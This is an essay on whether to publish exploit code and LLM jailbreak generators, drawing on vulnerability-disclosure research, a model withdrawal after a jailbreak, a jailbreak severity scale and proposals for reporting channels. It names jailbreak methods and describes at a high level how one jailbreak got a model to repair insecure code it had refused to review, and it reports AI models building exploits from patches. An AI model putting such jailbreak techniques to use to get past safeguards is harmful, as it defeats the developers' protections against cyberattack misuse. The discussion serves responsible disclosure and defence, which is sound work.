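Douglas McKee of Rapid7 argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that skilled attackers will write their own exploit for any valuable flaw, so secrecy mostly hurts defenders, who can't check whether their monitoring would detect the attack. Public code also helps defenders decide what to fix first, which matters because companies fix only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023).

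In that paper's model, which covers 192,035 flaws, published exploit code was the most informative group of predictors. The researchers also tested simple rules for what to patch, using attacks from December 2022. Attackers exploited 60.5% of the flaws in Metasploit that month, compared with 53.2% of those on the US government's list of flaws with known attacks. The Metasploit flaws also made up a larger share of the flaws under attack (14.9%, compared with 5.9%).

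Part of this benefit is circular, because if Metasploit makes attacks more likely, it helped to cause some of the attacks that its contents predict. A defender could also decide what is urgent from a notice that working code exists, but would need the code itself to test a defence.

The main argument against release is that the least skilled attackers gain the most. McKee concedes that they can run code they don't understand and that this makes attacks more likely. He also describes how, in December 2025, attackers used public exploit code for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours. His employer has an interest in public exploits, much as Kenna had an interest in showing that some flaws are urgent.

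It is less clear whether public exploit code makes companies patch faster. Cyentia found that companies took 63 days on average to fix a flaw when exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days when it came out after. But nobody can install a patch that doesn't exist, so the comparison is weak evidence of how code that researchers release with the patch or later affects patching speed.

Many researchers choose a middle course. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write proof-of-concept code. One publishes only after users have had a few months to patch, and another keeps finished exploits private for a year or two. A third said he distanced himself from the work after a complete exploit he had helped make ended up in the wrong hands and harmed several organisations.

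Waiting to publish exploit code makes sense because organisations install patches slowly. In Volume 6, the Cyentia Institute found that organisations typically take about a month after a patch to fix half of their vulnerable machines, and about five months to fix 80%.

### When AI can write the exploit from the patch

Delaying the release of exploit code helps only if attackers can't easily write their own in the meantime. Skilled people have long compared the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch fixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its models could do this and then write the exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

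The model had no source code for Windows. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026), it received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch, including the unpatched and patched versions of the program, an automated comparison of them and Microsoft's advisory. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that the eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. The first Firefox exploit took less than an hour, and users would have had to wait another 18 days for the fixed browser.

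Withholding exploit code therefore protects less than it used to, but it still offers some protection. More than half of the patches didn't yield a full exploit, and an attacker also has to find vulnerable targets and avoid detection, as The Decoder points out. Rebuilding a jailbreak from a paper, as Jailbreak Foundry does, is much easier than building an exploit from a patch, because a paper usually explains how the attack works, while a patch shows only what the vendor changed.

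Software maintainers disagree about how to respond. McKee thinks AI strengthens the case for publishing code, because defenders can turn an exploit into detection rules within seconds. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that somebody had found with AI, in which case there would be little point in keeping it secret during the repair. Bachmeyer (2026) went further in the same discussion and recommended refusing to keep such flaws secret and fixing them in public as fast as possible.

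In *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery*, Shephard (2026) warned that detailed descriptions of one flaw increasingly help in finding related ones. He had found this by using AI to search bug records and advisories. If he is right, the agreement on publishing descriptions may not last.

Saying less about a fix may not help much either. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a Linux developer who posted a fix openly but told only a closed group that it was important for security. Somebody else noticed the change, worked out its security implications and made them public.

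### Patching machines and fixing models

Exploit code and jailbreak generators are most alike in who benefits from their publication. In both fields, ready-made code is most useful to people who couldn't have written it themselves, and defenders need it to test their systems properly. AI is also making it easier in both fields to turn a description of an attack into a working program, which reduces the difference between publishing one and publishing the other.

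However, these measured effects don't transfer directly to jailbreak generators, and the 15-fold difference between flaws with and without exploit code is no basis for predicting what releasing PAIR or TAP would do. Exploit code for one flaw is more like a single jailbreak prompt, because both usually stop working after a fix. A jailbreak generator is closer to a fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs to software to find new flaws. Metasploit is most like collections of attacks such as PyRIT or the Jailbreak Foundry library.

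Fixes can also reach users faster on a hosted AI model than in installed software. After a software vendor writes a patch, millions of machines may still need it. Cyentia found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. A company that hosts an AI model can block a known prompt for all its customers within hours, so holding back the prompt until then prevents most of the harm that publication could do on that service.

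A software patch normally removes the flaw, but blocking a jailbreak prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place. A researcher who waits for a complete fix for a method like Best-of-N sampling may therefore never get one.

Hardware flaws are a better comparison for these methods, because a manufacturer often can't repair chips it has already sold. For such flaws, the 2019 blog post recommends giving the people responsible time to make exploitation harder, even if they can't remove the flaw. The equivalent for a general jailbreak method would be to delay publication until providers can detect its pattern of queries and ban the accounts behind it. Providers could do this, but only if the researcher has some way to warn them all.

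Open-weight models are harder to protect than unpatched computers. The owner of an unpatched computer is usually the potential victim and has a reason to install the patch. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model may be the attacker, and can keep using the old version after the developer releases a safer one. That attacker can often remove the model's refusals without a jailbreak generator, so companies that build products on open models have more to lose when one is published. If these companies are slow to switch to a safer version, their customers remain exposed, much like people with unpatched computers.

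Attacks are also easier to measure for software flaws than for jailbreaks. Software flaws have standard identification numbers, and security companies' sensors at tens of thousands of organisations record attempts to exploit each one. Jailbreaks have no comparable shared catalogue or network of sensors. AI companies could do a rough version of Cyentia's analysis by counting how often an attack style appears in their logs before and after its publication. This would miss attackers who change the style, but it would be more direct evidence than anything now public.

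## What code adds to a written description, compared across the cases

This comparison covers only a handful of jailbreak generators, whereas software security researchers can compare thousands of flaws with and without public exploit code. The last column of the table roughly estimates how much work remains for someone who has only the published text. The half hour for PAIR is Jailbreak Foundry's average over 30 attacks, and its agents could consult official code for most of them.

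| Case | Published | Withheld | Notice to developers | Work left for a reader with only the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Method, full instructions, code | Nothing a reader needs | None mentioned in the main text | A few days for a programmer in 2023, perhaps half an hour for AI agents in 2026 |
| TAP | Method, full instructions, code | Most of the successful prompts | The team reported its findings to the organisations concerned | Similar to PAIR |
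| Best-of-N sampling | Method, code | Nothing a reader needs | The team told other leading companies through an industry body | About an hour |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Core algorithm | Code, attack strings, some details of the algorithm | At least six weeks, to the two companies tested | Probably weeks for a specialist in early 2026 |
| GPT-Red | Training method, results, example attacks | Weights, parts of the training recipe | No mention of a warning to other developers | A large training run |
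| Jailbreak Foundry | The whole system, with 30 rebuilt attacks | Nothing a reader needs | The attacks were already published | Nobody has measured it |

Code saves a reader the most work when the text is incomplete or the method is hard to build. But the danger of a release also depends on what the jailbreak extracts. A program that saves someone a month of work matters little if it only extracts answers they could find with a search engine. Until the summer of 2026, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and that June the lack of a standard became a practical problem.

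### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past those safeguards, the US government put export controls on Fable and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable became available again on 1 July.

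The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, according to Fortune (2026). She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). By her account, Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

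In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the order hasty and misguided. She argued that these were ordinary requests from a defender's point of view, and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing software. Attackers could still use other models, including foreign ones that the United States can't control. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls.

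Anthropic's tests support Moussouris. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report. However, Anthropic had the most to lose from the controls, and it had chosen to show her the report. In mid-June she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, so few people could check her account.

Moussouris was only partly right that nobody could fix the behaviour. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. In a July follow-up, she complained that oversensitive safeguards were still hindering defenders.

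A report of a weak jailbreak, apparently done by hand, took a leading product offline worldwide for more than two weeks, so anyone who finds a jailbreak now has more at stake. Moussouris told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Developers now have more reason to want early warning of jailbreaks, but also to dispute how serious they are.

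### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

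- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and could do severe harm. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few results that work.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero.
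- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Capability gain closely resembles marginal hazard, since both depend on what attackers could already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

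Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two other examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a previously unknown critical flaw in popular software, if it becomes much worse when combined with other known problems, or if no fix is likely soon.

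### One technique published in three ways

Suppose a researcher invents a program that gets a well-defended model to write working exploits for many kinds of software flaw, and does so better than any public tool. The method is intricate enough that a skilled person would need several weeks to build the program from a full description. The scores below are in words and apply Anthropic's definitions to this invented case.

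| Axis | Private report to the developer | Published description | Published description and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | High |
| Breadth | High | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full | Full |

Publishing the description raises discoverability from zero to the maximum, even though hardly any reader could use it that week. Publishing the code can't raise that score further, but it raises ease of weaponization, because a reader can run the program without spending weeks building it. The private report also scores low rather than zero on ease, because Anthropic rates that axis as if the attacker already had the technique.

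If the method were as simple as Best-of-N sampling, the description alone would score high on ease of weaponization, and the code would change nothing. Whether releasing the code raises the overall level therefore depends mostly on how hard the program is to build.

*Redeploying Fable 5* had described the ease axis a little differently, with a low score for jailbreaks that need skilled prompting and many retries. That wording suits a person typing into a chat window, but a generator retries automatically, so an attack that needs thousands of attempts may take almost no human effort. The July draft's ease axis covers only effort and skill, which fits generators better.

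Partial publication is harder to score. Mitchell describes a middle step on the discoverability axis for techniques that ordinary safety testers would find, but a paper like the one on Boundary Point Jailbreaking doesn't fit any step well. One assessor could give it the full score because the core algorithm is public, while another could give it zero because the missing parts may take months of specialist work. The score matters because withholding such details is one of the main ways to publish a method without releasing the program.

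### What the scale leaves out

The scale doesn't measure whether an attack still works after a fix. A prompt that the developer can block within a day could get the same rating as a generator that finds a replacement hours later.

Assessors can raise the level when no fix is likely soon, which partly accounts for a generator's ability to find new weaknesses after a fix. But raising it is discretionary and depends on the current weakness in the model, not on that ability. A direct test would be to run the generator, let the developer block or train against what it found, and run it again. If it succeeded on 80 of 100 requests the first time and 60 the second, it would have kept three quarters of its usefulness, whereas a fixed prompt would usually keep almost none.

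The axes also leave out how many queries an attack needs and how many accounts an attacker would lose. Boundary Point Jailbreaking might score high once somebody had the code, even though it would be expensive to run against a provider that enforces account bans.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticises the jailbreak scale by comparing it with CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting it. US government agencies relied on it for years to decide what to patch first, until a federal directive replaced that approach with one that considers more of the circumstances. The article predicts the same problem for the jailbreak scale. It also points out that a jailbroken customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers.

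This criticism applies to generators too. A published generator could score high on all four axes even if criminals ignored it because simple cover stories worked just as well. That seems to be roughly what happened in the recorded misuse cases. Adding evidence of use to the scale would lower such a generator's score today, but the score might rise too late if attackers' habits changed.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose products it rates, and would prefer that an existing industry body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The article's author is a founding member of OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, so this preference isn't neutral. The concern about trust is still reasonable, given how much a rating could now cost a company.

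### What researchers actually release

Reviews of published papers suggest that few researchers do any such weighing. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. The developers of these agents face much the same decision about release as the developers of jailbreak generators.

| What the paper says about release | Papers | Share |
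|---|---|---|
| The code is public | 21 | 39% |
| No code, but the paper prints offensive prompts | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Nothing | 23 | 43% |

Half of the papers released code or prompts. Of the 31 that mention release, 27 (87%) released one or both. Some researchers who didn't mention release may have kept their code private out of caution, but a reader can't tell.

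Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers acknowledge that criminals could misuse the agent, while only 15% report a concrete countermeasure. The countermeasures they counted were restricting access, reporting a vulnerability or bypass, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. By contrast, 91% describe precautions that protect the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network.

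Papers that mention misuse released code or prompts more often than papers that don't. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 mention misuse, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither. An ethics statement is therefore a poor sign of whether a team was cautious. Perhaps researchers who release a tool feel more need to justify it.

Nine of the papers describe bypassing a model's refusals so that their agents would work, and none mentions telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a by-product that isn't worth reporting. Happe and Cito could judge only what the papers say, though, and some teams may have reported a bypass privately.

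Conference rules could change these habits. Six major security conferences had ethics requirements for 2026, and all six can reject a paper that ignores them. USENIX Security has some of the strictest, since authors must describe how they reduce possible harms or list the ones they don't address. But Happe and Cito expect authors could meet most of the requirements by writing about harm without doing anything to prevent it.

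An earlier survey, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), covers research closer to jailbreaking. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues studied 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks against language technology and defences against them. They checked whether each paper discussed misuse, whether its researchers had told affected companies in advance, and whether it linked to working code, since some links led to empty repositories. They concluded that harm reduction and responsible disclosure, both long-standing norms in computer security, weren't widespread in this field.

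Lent and colleagues encourage releasing code where appropriate, because most researchers who work on defences have few resources and can help one another by sharing. They compare much of the field to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission but with good intentions, guided only by their own judgement. Their survey leaves out preprints, the form in which many jailbreak papers first appear, and gives the TAP paper as one example. Practice among the people who build generators could be better or worse than these figures suggest.

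### Delay, redaction and access on request

Researchers have several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. They can delay the release, leave parts out, or give the sensitive parts only to people who ask and have a good reason.

Delaying publication keeps a technique nearly impossible to discover while developers prepare. A team can publish the text and the code at different times, for example an outline after six weeks and the program some months later. If the method is simple, though, readers can write the program from the outline, so delaying the code would protect very little.

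How well redaction works depends on whether readers can replace what is missing. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five test requests, but explained the method in detail and released the attacker model, which can write new prompts. Owiredu-Ashley ran this model on four high-end processors and finished all 15 conversations in 65 minutes. Cloud companies rent such hardware by the hour, so the redaction mainly stops people who don't know how to run a large model.

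Redaction was more useful in Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because the missing details were hard to reconstruct when the paper came out. Leaving out an attacker's instructions, as the journal version of the study on reasoning models did, is probably somewhere in between, because readers would have to write and test their own. AI agents may soon do that well.

Access on request lets other researchers check a result without giving the material to everyone. But the research team has to judge strangers whose identities it may have no way to verify, and it may not answer requests for long. Recipients can also leak what they get. An institution such as MLCommons could manage access better than individual authors. Restricted access has been rare so far. Only four of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed restricted or withheld anything for stated security reasons.

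### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Delay achieves little if developers don't hear about the attack in the meantime. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a definite way to report a jailbreak.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use bug bounties for jailbreaks that reveal how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. This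 is a particular problem for generators, which often work on several companies' models.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay researchers, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after Fable's withdrawal.

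At other companies, a report may get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that each developer could make immediately:

1. Confidentiality agreements would cover only full prompts and harmful responses. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or once an agreed period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time.
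2. Developers would publish the criteria by which they judge severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
3. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
4. Developers would regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release statistics on how long fixes take. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that center, though developers don't have to respond.

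The option to publish after an agreed period is important for generators, because a complete fix may never come. But a general description reveals far more of Best-of-N sampling than of Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The proposal also covers prompts and responses without mentioning the programs that produce them, so a clearinghouse would need a rule for those programs. It would also have to protect them well, since a collection of working generators from many research teams would be valuable to thieves.

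### The developers' side

Developers have a good reason to want confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before a fix, anyone can use it to get dangerous information from the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that current agreements last long after the danger has passed, when they mostly protect the company's reputation. They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could help somebody sue them. They offer little direct evidence for this, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a company ignored a report for that reason or because its safety team was overworked.

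Anthropic responded to the June episode by asking for shared standards. It argues that a common scale would help companies decide which reports to handle first and help governments decide when to act. It has promised to start work on a defence as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks, so officials may hear about one that a researcher reports to Anthropic.

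According to AI Frontiers, Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

Both sides describe part of the problem. Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report in less than three weeks, so a narrow jailbreak can be fixed quickly. Google's description fits a generator better, particularly one that exploits a basic weakness of models or classifiers. Reporting a generator early can still help, because developers can add partial defences before they have a complete fix.

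Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found that a user can mark a single response as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but has nowhere to explain the method that produced it.
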